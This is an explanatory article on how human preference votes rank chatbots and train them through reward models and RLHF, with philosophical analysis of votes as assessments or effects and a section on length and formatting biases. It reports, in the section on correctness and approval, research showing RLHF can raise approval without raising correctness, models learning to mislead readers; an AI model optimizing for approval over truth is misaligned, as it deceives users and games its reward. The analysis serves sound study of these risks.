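# Human preference votes on AI answers: assessments of content or effects on the reader

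## How readers' votes become a training signal

A human preference vote is a person's statement, made on reading, of which of two AI answers is better. Chatbot developers collect very large numbers of these votes and use them to rank chatbots. They also use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that its answers score higher with a predictor of human votes. People naturally treat a vote as an accurate or mistaken assessment of the answer, but it is also an effect of the answer on the reader. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only counts votes, but it matters a great deal when a developer trains a model to win them, because training strengthens whatever causes a favourable vote.

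### One click

Suppose a user of Arena (originally Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can put a question to two chatbots at once, asks for a short Python function that returns the median of a list of prices. Two answers appear side by side. The left one is a few lines of code that sort the list and take the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The right one has a friendly opening, a comment on every line, an example with five prices, and code that always picks a single value from the list. For the prices 2, 4, 6 and 9, the left function correctly returns 5 and the right function returns 6. The user skims both answers, likes the explanation on the right, and votes for that answer.

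On Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, votes, and only then sees the names of the models, according to the site's *How It Works*. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the official ranking, according to its *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, explains that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because nobody can hold a crowd of strangers to one grading rubric. Users only have to pick the better answer, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

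This makes voting easy and leaves the criterion to the voter. Our user may have voted for the explanation, for the layout, or because she believed the code was correct. The dataset includes her prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not her reason.

Arena pools each vote with others to rate the chatbots. It also shares some of the feedback with developers, and its April 2026 leaderboard policy lets them test unreleased models on the site under code names and receive the conversation data. Developers also pay annotators to make the same kind of comparison.

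### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength score. The probability that a voter prefers chatbot A to chatbot B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

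Chiang and colleagues reported that by January 2024 GPT-4-turbo had won 68% of its 2,564 battles against GPT-4-0613, an older version of the same OpenAI model. By the formula, the gap between their scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. GPT-4-turbo had also won 75% of 1,192 battles against Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, so its score is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, above Mixtral's. Because all the scores lie on one scale, GPT-4-0613 should score about 0.35 above Mixtral and beat it in 58% or 59% of battles. Voters who compared those two directly preferred GPT-4-0613 in 59% of 263 battles. The real procedure uses all pairs at once to find the scores that make the full set of votes most probable.

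Only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, which is why Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero. A single score per model also cannot represent a cycle, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The formula can also account for influences on votes that are unrelated to the chatbots' strength. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left of the screen, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The preference for the left, at least, is not an assessment of the answer, since moving an answer to the left doesn't improve it. Arena added a term to the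 formula for each bias so that the fit no longer credits the advantage to the model. Style control adjusts for length and formatting in the same way.

### From votes to a reward

A leaderboard needs one score per chatbot, but training needs a score for every answer, and a training run produces far more answers than people could vote on. Developers therefore replace the live reader with a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score.

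To fit it they use the Bradley-Terry formula again, with individual answers in place of chatbots. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the standard recipe. For each pair, the network's two scores imply a probability that the reader would choose the answer she did in fact choose. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

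$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Suppose that a half-trained reward model gives the correct median function a score of 0.9 and the faulty one 0.2, and our user chose the faulty one. The scores imply a probability of 33% for her vote and a loss of 1.10. A training step adjusts the network's weights to raise the score of the chosen answer and lower the score of the rejected one. The size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability, here 0.67, so votes that the network predicted badly change it most. If repeated steps bring the scores to 1.0 for the faulty function and 0.3 for the correct one, the implied probability rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.40, which counts as an improvement by the reward model's training measure.

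One vote has very little effect, and votes from people who notice the bug push the other way. The network learns the pattern over many thousands of pairs. As a result, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the annotator was using. It will track working code if voters check the code, or comments and a friendly opening if they respond to those.

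In the RLHF step that follows, the chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many prompts, usually with a penalty that stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. No person reads the answers during this process. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimization, but the votes still serve as the training signal.

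### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

The median function is faulty, but a reader approved of it. If other voters behaved as she did, the reward model will predict approval for similar answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures correctness, human approval and predicted approval separately. Its programming experiment used APPS, a collection of problems with unit tests, which automatically run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. It counted as approved if a student with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code, judged it more than 50% likely to be correct. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model to predict approval, so they based a substitute on a pilot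 in which their evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The substitute reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

The stand-in, a crude check that copies the readers' habits, correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one student's verdict correlated with another's (0.63). Correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. The median function shows how a wrong answer can win approval, since it passes a quick test with five prices but would fail one with four. Wen and colleagues later found that training can raise approval without raising correctness.

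Correctness also sometimes depends on human judgement. In the same paper's question-answering task, the answer key for each question came from three to five people who read a long passage without a time limit, whereas the evaluators had three minutes. The gap between correctness and approval in that task is therefore a difference between careful and hurried readers. Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key.

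The best figures for chatbots in ordinary use come from Arena, which in 2026 added an optional ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. Search agents checked over 2 million claims from real battles and found 87% of those in text battles accurate. Across models, vote scores and accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation; Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". The weak correlation is partly harmless, since a chatbot that declines to answer makes no false claims and also wins few votes. The comparison is also between whole models, and machines did the checking, so it does not give the chance that a particular winning answer is wrong. Still, the weak correlation means that a chatbot's place in the vote ranking is a poor guide to how often its claims are true.

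### How much votes still count

Human votes are now one of several training signals. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists annotators, experts, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources of preference labels, and these sources are no longer clearly separate. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for instance, trains a model to write grading rubrics for long research reports. The model's reward depends partly on whether a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected, and partly on a format check and another language model's assessment of the rubric. The rubrics then supply the reward for the system that writes the reports, so human comparisons still influence that system, but only indirectly.

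The number of votes used to rank chatbots keeps growing, and Arena reported more than 82 million in June 2026. At the end of July 2026, the company also launched AutoEval, which ranks a newly released chatbot in under an hour using votes from a reward model instead of people. Arena trained such a model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on chatbots released later. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. The model evidently predicts readers' approval of whole chatbots very well, but this result doesn't show whether the predicted or actual votes match correctness.

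Evidence about training is patchier. The clearest case dates from April 2025, when Arena said that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customized "to optimize for human preference"; Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the statement. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report over 250,000 votes on the French government's own arena, which publishes them partly so that others can use them for RLHF. Arena claimed, in an introduction written when the site was called LMArena, that votes have already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. That is plausible, but Arena has an interest in saying so because it sells evaluations to the laboratories. Lambert, who has less to gain, considers preference data such a rich source that it is difficult to replace. It is unclear from these sources how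 much of a leading chatbot's training relies on votes rather than automatic tests or model graders.

### Text or aftermath

A developer can compute a reward from the text of an answer or from what happens after someone receives it. Word count, a match with an answer key and a reward model's score are all computed from the text, so the same prompt and answer give the same number, whoever reads the answer and whatever they do next. A unit test also belongs in this group because, although it runs the program, it does so in a closed setting where the same code gives the same result. The second kind of reward can be computed only later. It might depend on whether our user's price list came out right the following week, or on whether she came back to complain. Arena's ranking of agents, which are chatbots that carry out whole tasks with software tools, relies heavily on such signals. Arena records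 whether users mark a task as a success, whether they praise or complain, and whether they accept a fix after correcting the agent.

A model trained on text rewards learns to produce certain texts, while aftermath rewards reinforce whatever led to the good outcome, which can include changes in the people involved.

A reader's vote is hard to classify as either an assessment of content or an effect on the reader. Our user had only the text in front of her and was trying to do the job of an answer key, so her click resembles a computation on the text carried out by a person. But the click was also the answer's earliest effect, and it depended on how long she looked, what she already knew about medians, and perhaps which side of the screen the answer was on. A reward model complicates the classification further because it predicts a reader's reaction from the text alone.

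## A vote as an assessment and as an effect on the reader

Something happens in the reader between the text and the click. She takes in the answer, it leaves her in some state of mind, and that state leads her to press a button. Write $c$ for the content of the answers in front of her, $p$ for their presentation, and $r$ for the reader herself, including what she knows and how long she looks. The process is then

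$$(c,\,p)\;\longrightarrow\; s=f(c,p,r)\;\longrightarrow\; v=g(s)$$

where $s$ is the state she ends up in and $v$ is her vote. The state is usually a mixture. The user who asked for a median function may have believed that the right-hand code worked, liked the comments, and enjoyed the friendly opening. That belief would be false. The enjoyment would be neither true nor false.

A vote $v$ can be treated as an assessment, meaning a claim that answer A is better than answer B by some standard $Q$. The claim is correct if $Q(A) > Q(B)$ and mistaken if $Q(A) < Q(B)$. The vote can also be treated as an effect on the reader, meaning an event that has some probability $P(v \mid c,p,r)$ when a reader of this kind reads texts of this kind. An event cannot be mistaken, so on this view one can only ask what caused the vote and what else would have caused it.

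A vote can be described as a reader's assessment of an answer or as an effect the answer had on the reader, and the two descriptions support different conclusions. If we treat the vote only as an effect, we can conclude that similar answers will probably win votes from similar readers. To conclude that the code in an answer works, we have to treat the vote as the reader's claim that it works, and that claim has to be correct. The claim also needs a standard. Wen and colleagues supplied one by asking students how likely a program was to be correct. Arena leaves the standard to each voter, so its voters have no single claim to get right.

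In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a similar contrast between judgment and sentiment, as part of a view he went on to qualify. On that view, a judgment refers to a fact outside the mind, so only one of a thousand different opinions on the same subject is true. A sentiment "has a reference to nothing beyond itself", so a thousand people can feel a thousand different things about the same object and all be right. A vote fits this scheme poorly because the reader has both a judgment and a sentiment, and one click has to express them together.

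### What the answer does and what the voter does

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. A locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. An illocutionary act, such as warning, ordering or arguing, is performed in uttering them and depends on convention. A perlocutionary act is bringing about a consequence by uttering them, such as alarming or persuading somebody. Austin illustrates the three with "he said that", "he argued that" and "he convinced me that". His rough test for telling illocutionary from perlocutionary acts is whether the verb works in the first person as a way of doing the thing. People say "I argue that" and "I warn you that", but not "I convince you that". One can therefore tell whether someone was arguing without asking whether he convinced anyone.

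Perlocutionary effects need not be intended. In Austin's example, a speaker deters someone from a plan by telling him, perhaps innocently, what its consequences would be. The term can therefore describe a chatbot answer's effect on a reader whether or not chatbots intend anything. If the answer convinced the user that the faulty function worked, her belief was a perlocutionary effect, and her click was a further consequence.

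By clicking, she also announces a verdict, which Austin counted as an illocutionary act. The same click is thus both the last effect in the series that the answer had on her and the start of what she tells Arena. We can read the vote as an effect and trace it back to the answer, or read it as an assessment and ask whether her verdict is right.

In a footnote to his lectures, Austin notes that a person who throws a tomato at a political meeting shows that he objects, yet the throw is neither true nor false. He adds that a statement can have any number of effects on its audience and still be true or false. The median function therefore remains wrong about the prices 2, 4, 6 and 9 no matter how many readers it pleased. Whether a click is more like the throw or the statement depends largely on the question beside the button. A click that answers "Which function returns the median?" is a statement,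 whereas a click on a bare thumbs-up icon is closer to the throw.

Austin started from an opposition between making statements and doing things. Kaufmann recounts in *A Plea for Perlocutions* that he gave it up halfway through the lectures and replaced it with the three acts, because one utterance can be several of them at once. Sorting votes into assessments and effects has the same problem, because one vote can be both.

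### The thermometer objection

A critic may say that the contrast between an assessment and an effect is empty. A thermometer reading in a bath is an effect of the water's heat on the mercury, yet everyone takes it as a report of the temperature. Bathroom scales and blood tests work the same way. If being an effect prevented something from being a report, there would be no reports, so calling a vote "an effect on the reader" doesn't help us judge its worth.

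The critic is right that calling a vote an effect does not by itself discredit it. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a hogshead. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other good apart from a taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When someone empties the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The taste was an effect of the wine on the two men's tongues, and it also accurately indicated the leather and iron in the barrel, which the people who laughed had missed.

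A better question is what the answer's effect on the reader tracks. A reading tracks a quantity over some range of cases if it changes when the quantity changes and stays the same when only other things change. People can check this for a thermometer by putting it in ice water and then in boiling water, varying its depth in the same bath, and comparing it with a second thermometer. They can calibrate a reader of chatbot answers in the same way, provided that someone has an independent way of telling good answers from bad ones.

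Tracking can also fail when someone starts to choose cases by their readings. Suppose a landlord's contract requires the thermometer on the living-room wall to show 20 degrees. He can heat the flat, or he can put a small lamp under the thermometer. With the lamp, the thermometer still measures the temperature of its bulb correctly, but it no longer gives the temperature of the room. A tenant could compare last winter's readings, from before the lamp was there, with that winter's room temperatures and find almost exact agreement, but this would reveal nothing about the lamp. Similarly, votes may track quality well among the answers that chatbots happen to write and badly among answers that a developer has selected for the votes they win.

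Austin remarked that words cause effects in people in a fundamentally different sense from physical pressure, because they work through the conventions of language. A reader can notice that she is enjoying an answer's tone, set that aside and go back to the code, whereas a thermometer cannot correct for the heat of a nearby lamp. But her ability to reflect on what she reads also gives a text more ways to mislead her. An answer can offer a bad argument, and if she accepts it, she will sincerely repeat it when asked to justify her vote.

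### Three tests

The state $s$ depends on the content, the presentation and the reader, so an experimenter can change one of these at a time to find out which ones affect the vote.

The presentation test changes how an answer looks and reads but not its content. If votes assess content, the answer's share of votes should stay the same. The correctness test makes a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If votes assess content, this should change the share. The reader test shows the same texts to different people, or to the same kind of people with more time or knowledge, to measure how much of the vote comes from the person.

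Suppose an experimenter writes four versions of the median answer, two with the correct code and two with the faulty code. In each pair, one version is plain and the other has a friendly opening, coloured headings and emoji. Every version competes against the same rival answer from another chatbot. One group of readers skims the answers, and another runs the code on several lists of prices. The numbers below are invented.

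| Version of the answer (invented data) | Share of votes from readers who skim | Share of votes from readers who run the code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code, plain | 50% | 55% |
| Correct code, decorated | 68% | 57% |
| Faulty code, plain | 46% | 12% |
| Faulty code, decorated | 64% | 13% |

Among the skimmers, decoration adds 18 points whether or not the code works, while correctness adds 4. Among the readers who run the code, decoration adds 1 or 2 points and correctness adds 43 or 44. The skimmers' votes fail both tests that concern the answer, correctness and presentation. The votes of readers who run the code easily pass the correctness test and very nearly pass the presentation test.

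The Bradley-Terry scale measures the effects of decoration and correctness in the same unit, the score gap between each version and the fixed rival. For the skimmers, decorating the correct answer moves the gap from 0 to 0.75, and repairing the plain faulty answer moves it from −0.16 to 0, so decoration has nearly five times the effect of correctness. For the readers who run the code, decoration adds about 0.08 and correctness about 2.2.

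The reader test explains what happens when a site pools the two groups' votes. The decorated faulty answer wins 64% of the skimmers' votes and 13% of the other readers' votes, while the plain correct answer wins 50% and 55%. If half of the voters skim, the faulty answer gets 38.5% overall and the correct one 52.5%. The two tie when three quarters of the voters skim, and the faulty answer wins if more do. The answers stay the same, so these changes come only from the mix of readers, and the pooled totals alone don't show how much of the result is due to that mix.

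An experimenter has to change the texts deliberately, because a correlation in existing data can be misleading. Suppose that the skimmers vote on 50 correct and 50 faulty answers. The better chatbots also format more, so 45 of the correct answers are decorated and 45 of the faulty ones are plain. The correct answers then win an average of 66.2% of the votes and the faulty ones 47.8%. Correctness accounts for only 4 points of this gap of about 18 and decoration for the other 14, so the gap overstates how well the skimmers judge correctness. Once every chatbot decorates its answers, the shares are 68% and 64%, a gap of only 4 points. Style control has to estimate the two influences from votes already cast, whereas these tests separate them by design.

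Presentation and content cannot always be separated. Commenting every line of code is partly presentation, but accurate comments also describe the code, so a reader who rewards them may be rewarding content. For this reason, the experimenter in the example added emoji and headings and left the comments alone. The correctness test requires an error that readers could in principle find. If no reader could find it in the time allowed, a vote that the error doesn't change is not a sign of carelessness, though it is still a poor guide to correctness.

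In the reader test, the skimmers and the readers who run the code disagree about a matter of fact, and the second group is right. In other disagreements neither side is wrong. Hume gives the example of a man whose favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. He thought such preferences innocent and unavoidable, and saw no standard that could settle them. Whether a split vote shows that some voters are wrong therefore depends on the quality they are judging.

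All three tests also concern proportions of votes, so they describe a population of readers in certain conditions and don't show whether any single vote was an assessment or an effect. The user who preferred the faulty function can't read it for the first time again without the comments, so nobody can observe how she would have voted.

### Qualities that consist in a response

Everything so far has assumed that an answer's quality is one thing and the reader's reaction another. For the median function this is obviously true, and for a joke it is obviously doubtful. Philosophers call a quality response-dependent if having it consists in producing a certain response in certain people under certain conditions:

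$$x \text{ has } Q \iff x \text{ would produce response } R \text{ in readers } S \text{ under conditions } C$$

Hume did not use the term, but his remark about colour has this form. He wrote that people call the colour an object shows in daylight to a healthy eye its true and real colour, even though he took colour to be merely a "phantasm of the senses". People can still be wrong about such qualities. Someone who picks a sock from a dark drawer and calls it black is mistaken if it looks navy blue in daylight, even though being navy blue consists in how the sock looks to people.

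Under the formula, approval is itself the goal only when the response $R$ is approval or something that approval directly expresses, the voter is among the readers $S$ who count, and the vote is cast under the conditions $C$. When any of these requirements is not met, a vote can still be evidence of quality if it tracks the response or the fact that matters. Otherwise, it is neither the goal nor evidence. The result differs across five kinds of answer.

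Votes on jokes come closest to purely recording an effect on the reader. A person who asks a chatbot for a joke about her cat wants to be amused, and she is the only judge of whether she was. The presentation test is of little use here because wording and timing are a large part of what makes a joke funny, so a joke that stops being funny when rephrased has become a worse joke. The reader test will show large differences between readers, most of them legitimate. Even so, the person who asked may vote for the joke that seems cleverer, or the one that does not offend her, when the other made her laugh. An annotator who rates the same joke on behalf of strangers can treat his own amusement only as evidence of theirs.

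A comforting message also succeeds or fails by the response it produces, but the person who responds is often not the voter. Suppose a man asks for a few lines to send to a friend whose mother has died, and votes for the version he finds moving. The message succeeds if it consoles the friend, so his vote is at best a well-informed guess. If the grieving person is the user, her own sense of comfort is much closer to the goal. Yet a message can comfort her by saying something false, for instance that nothing could have saved her mother when an earlier visit to the doctor might have. Her response determines whether the message consoles her but not whether it is true, and her vote for "the better message" doesn't show how she weighed comfort against truth.

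Like a joke, an explanation aims to change the reader, but the change it aims at is understanding, which shows in what the reader can do afterwards. A reader can feel that something is clear without understanding it. The user may find the right-hand answer very clear, with its comments and its worked example of five prices. But if she has learned from that answer, she will say that the median of 2, 4, 6 and 9 is 6, when it is 5. She has followed the explanation completely and learned an error from it. Her vote expresses a feeling of clarity, so it is evidence of understanding only to the extent that this feeling accompanies the skill. The presentation test is hard to interpret for the same reason. A diagram deserves its votes if it helps readers solve new problems, but not if it merely makes them feel that they could. Only testing the readers afterwards can distinguish these cases.

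The validity of a proof does not depend on how readers respond to it. Austin's distinction between arguing and convincing applies directly, because a chatbot can convince a class of students with an argument that proves nothing. A mathematician's approval after checking each line is good evidence that a proof is valid. A vote from a reader who cannot follow the notation and picks the proof with the more confident conclusion gives no evidence of validity, so counting both votes equally mixes evidence with noise. A proof's readability, however, does depend on how suitable readers respond.

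Buying advice combines these cases. Suppose someone asks which washing machine to get for a small flat. Part of the answer is factual, such as the machine's width and how often it breaks down. Another part concerns her satisfaction, which is a response to the machine after months of use, but she votes after half a minute with the text. Her approval therefore combines a forecast of how she will feel with her beliefs about the facts. If she has owned a similar machine, the forecast may be quite informative. An annotator who will never buy one, and who has no information except the two answers, can judge which advice sounds more sensible, but that may be neither the goal nor useful evidence of it.

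If a developer collects all these votes in one dataset, the dataset doesn't show whether the reader's approval was the goal of the answer, evidence of something else, or not evidence at all. Anyone who trains on it has to work that out from what they know about the request and the reader.

### Whose response counts

The formula for response-dependence leaves open which readers and which conditions count, and Hume spends most of his essay trying to specify them for literature. He accepted that beauty belongs to sentiment and is not a quality in the works themselves, but he thought it absurd to call all sentiments equal. He wrote that ranking the translator John Ogilby level with Milton was as extravagant as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

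Hume held that the rules of good writing come from experience and record what has been found to please in all countries and ages. Critics complained of the Italian poet Ariosto's improbable plots and his mixture of serious and comic styles. Hume replied that Ariosto pleases through other qualities, despite these. But if the supposed faults were the source of the pleasure, he continued, that would count against the critics' rules, because things that are found to please "cannot be faults". A defender of preference votes could argue in the same way that if readers like emoji, a rule against emoji is mistaken.

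Hume counts a response only when it is made under suitable conditions, so this view does not defend whatever wins the most votes. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, and a man with jaundice does not give verdicts on colours. Judging a piece of writing also requires serenity, attention, and more than one reading. Hume wrote that a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first perusal hides a work's merits and faults, and that a florid and superficial kind of beauty pleases at first but soon palls. This is an early and fairly exact description of the problem with voting straight after reading, when a reaction that would fade on a second reading still produces a full vote.

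In Hume's view, only a few people qualify as judges. They have good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience in making comparisons, and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. An arena offers only a narrow kind of comparison, since comparing two mediocre condolence letters does not give a reader the acquaintance with excellent ones that Hume had in mind. Freedom from prejudice is particularly relevant to annotators because, for Hume, it includes putting oneself in the position of the author's intended audience, which an annotator has to do when judging a message meant for somebody else.

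Hume's standard of taste looks circular if good works are those that good judges admire and good judges are those who admire good works. Hume answered that whether a person has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This answer only partly succeeds. One can establish that a reader has practice, or is not a friend of the author, without consulting his literary verdicts. To establish his delicacy of taste, however, Hume recommended appealing to models and principles that long consent has established, so past approval becomes a test of the present judge. In the hogshead story, the key in the barrel settled the matter without any such appeal. Hume conceded that if nobody had emptied the barrel, the kinsmen would have been just as right, but it would have been much harder to prove it to the people who laughed at them. Running a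 program can provide a similar check on a judgment of code, but there may be no such check for a letter of condolence.

Hume's essay should not be relied on too heavily by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that discussions which concentrate on it misrepresent how closely his views on taste are connected to the rest of his philosophy. Still, the essay shows that a quality can consist in people's responses even though most people's responses, on most occasions, are poor evidence of it. So even for jokes and consolation, where approval comes closest to being the goal, a developer has to specify whose approval counts and when.

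### The poem and its results

In the mid-twentieth century, the American critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in *The Affective Fallacy* against judging a text by its effects on people. They defined the fallacy as confusing a poem with its results, or what it is with what it does. They wrote that a critic who makes this mistake starts by trying to derive the standard of criticism from a poem's psychological effects and ends in impressionism and relativism, and that the poem tends to disappear as an object of judgment.

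Their reason was that nobody can refute a reader's report that a story gave her vivid images or intense feelings, and no critic can use it. They called such reports "either too physiological or… too vague". A vote gives even less information, because it records which answer the reader favoured but not what she felt.

Wimsatt and Beardsley did think some reports of a response are useful. The more specific an account of an emotion is, they wrote, the closer it comes to an account of the reasons for it, and so of the poem itself. It is then also a better guide to what other sufficiently informed readers will feel. Suppose one voter says "I preferred the left answer" and another says "I preferred the left answer because the right one never averages the two middle values". The second voter is also reporting a response, but anyone can check the reason against the code. On this argument, asking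 for reasons makes a vote more of an assessment and less of an effect, but not purely an assessment, because the reason a reader gives afterwards may not be what made her click.

Whether the charge of fallacy is fair depends on the quality being judged. For a proof, it is a mistake to confuse what it is with what it does. But Hume held that each kind of writing has its own purpose, with eloquence meant to persuade, history to instruct and poetry to please, and that a critic should judge it by how well it achieves that purpose. If he is right, a critic who ignores a poem's effect on readers ignores its purpose, and the same goes for a joke written at a user's request.

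The best-known reply came from the American critic Stanley Fish in his essay "Literature in the Reader" (1970). Fish proposed that critics ask what a sentence does, word by word, as a reader moves through it, instead of what it means. Literariness' *Affective Stylistics* (2016) describes the method as a slow-motion analysis of how a text structures the reader's response. Fish argued that Wimsatt and Beardsley had too narrow an idea of what a response is. Culler, in *Deconstruction*, quotes him as including not only "tears, prickles" and other psychological symptoms but all the precise mental operations of reading, such as forming complete thoughts, making and regretting judgments, and following logical steps.

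That reply is correct about votes. The reader's state $s$ contains beliefs and inferences as well as pleasure. When she works out that the faulty function returns 6 for the prices 2, 4, 6 and 9, that inference happens in her as she reads. An assessment is one sort of effect on a reader, in which she comes to a belief by examining the content. Fish's point therefore shows that effects are not merely emotional, but it does not show that a particular reader's mental operations have gone well.

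Fish's prize example raises that difficulty. The seventeenth-century writer Thomas Browne begins a sentence with "That Judas perished by hanging himself, there is no certainty in Scripture". On Fish's account, the opening clause leads the reader to believe that Browne affirms the hanging, so the reader expects "doubt" after "no" and is confused by "certainty". A reviewer of Fish's book for The New York Review of Books reported having no such experience. He found the account absurd and saw no reason to defer to Fish's response over his own. This is a small instance of the reader test, in which the same text had different effects on two educated readers.

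Fish had foreseen that not every reader would qualify. The reader he meant had to speak the language competently, know what its words mean and have "literary competence". The reviewer objected that this last condition doesn't help when two careful readers differ, because saying that one of them has more literary competence only restates that one prefers his response. Hume's position is stronger here than Fish's, because some of his qualifications, above all practice, can be checked without looking at the verdict. The check is stronger still for code, since a reader who runs the program has done something that others can repeat.

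Fish later gave up trying to secure objectivity. In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), he wrote that his new view "relieves me of the obligation to be right" and asks him only to be interesting. By 1980 he held that meanings belong to interpretive communities, groups of readers who share strategies for making sense of what they read, rather than to fixed texts or free individual readers. In one of his stories, a class interprets a list of six critics' names, left on the blackboard from an earlier lesson, as a religious poem. The text stays the same, but the readers' response changes with their expectations.

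People who vote on chatbots may well form something like an interpretive community. Regular voters might come to treat headings and bullet points as marks of thoroughness, and would then see thoroughness in any answer that had them. If being thorough meant only seeming thorough to these voters, they could not be wrong about it. Fish's reviewer objected that a strategy of interpretation may determine what kind of evidence counts, but not what the evidence turns out to be, any more than Galileo created the mountains of the moon by building a telescope. Likewise, voters can decide that headings matter to them, but not how many of an answer's claims are true.

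## What length and formatting do to votes

Researchers know more about how length and formatting relate to votes than about any other part of presentation, because a program can count words, headings, list items and bold phrases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 Arena battles. The winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Emoji were rare, and more common among the losers.

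These gaps could appear even if every voter ignored length, because a chatbot that gives better answers may also write longer ones.

### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a way to estimate the two influences separately. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. It gave presentation its own terms in the Bradley-Terry formula. For every battle, it counted four things in each answer: tokens (the word fragments in which a language model processes text), headers, bold phrases and lists. It then turned each pair of counts into a relative difference:

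$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{\text{count}_A - \text{count}_B}{\text{count}_A + \text{count}_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1020, or 0.02, whereas answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Normalizing then puts the four features on a common scale. Each feature gets a coefficient $\gamma$, which enters the formula beside the chatbots' scores:

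$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

A logistic regression finds the scores and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose chatbot B wins 60% of its battles against chatbot A, which puts it 0.41 ahead, and B's answers are typically one unit longer on the normalized scale. If the regression estimates a length coefficient of 0.24 from all the battles on the site, it assigns 0.24 of B's lead to length and leaves 0.17. The formula then predicts that B would win only 54% of battles between answers of the same length.

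This regression fits a separate score for each chatbot, so a chatbot's usual length has little influence on the length coefficient. The estimate comes mostly from battles in which the difference in length between the two answers was larger or smaller than usual for those two chatbots.

### The ranking of August 2024

Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place on Arena's overall leaderboard because their scores were too close to separate. LMSYS published their ranks after controlling for length, for the three formatting features, and for all four together.

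| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose further than any of these, from 16th to 10th, and Grok-2 fell from second to fifth. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in ChatGPT stayed first under every control. LMSYS also ran the analysis on a subset of hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th. Its summary listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

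When LMSYS included all four features in the regression, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large. Long answers tend to contain lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists reflects the effects of both.

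LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational, so hidden influences could distort it. In its example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression would count the votes the explanation earns as votes for length. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomized trials to settle the matter.

### How much a longer answer gains

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the formula to emoji and tone. A Gemini model labeled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficients for length and formatting hardly changed.

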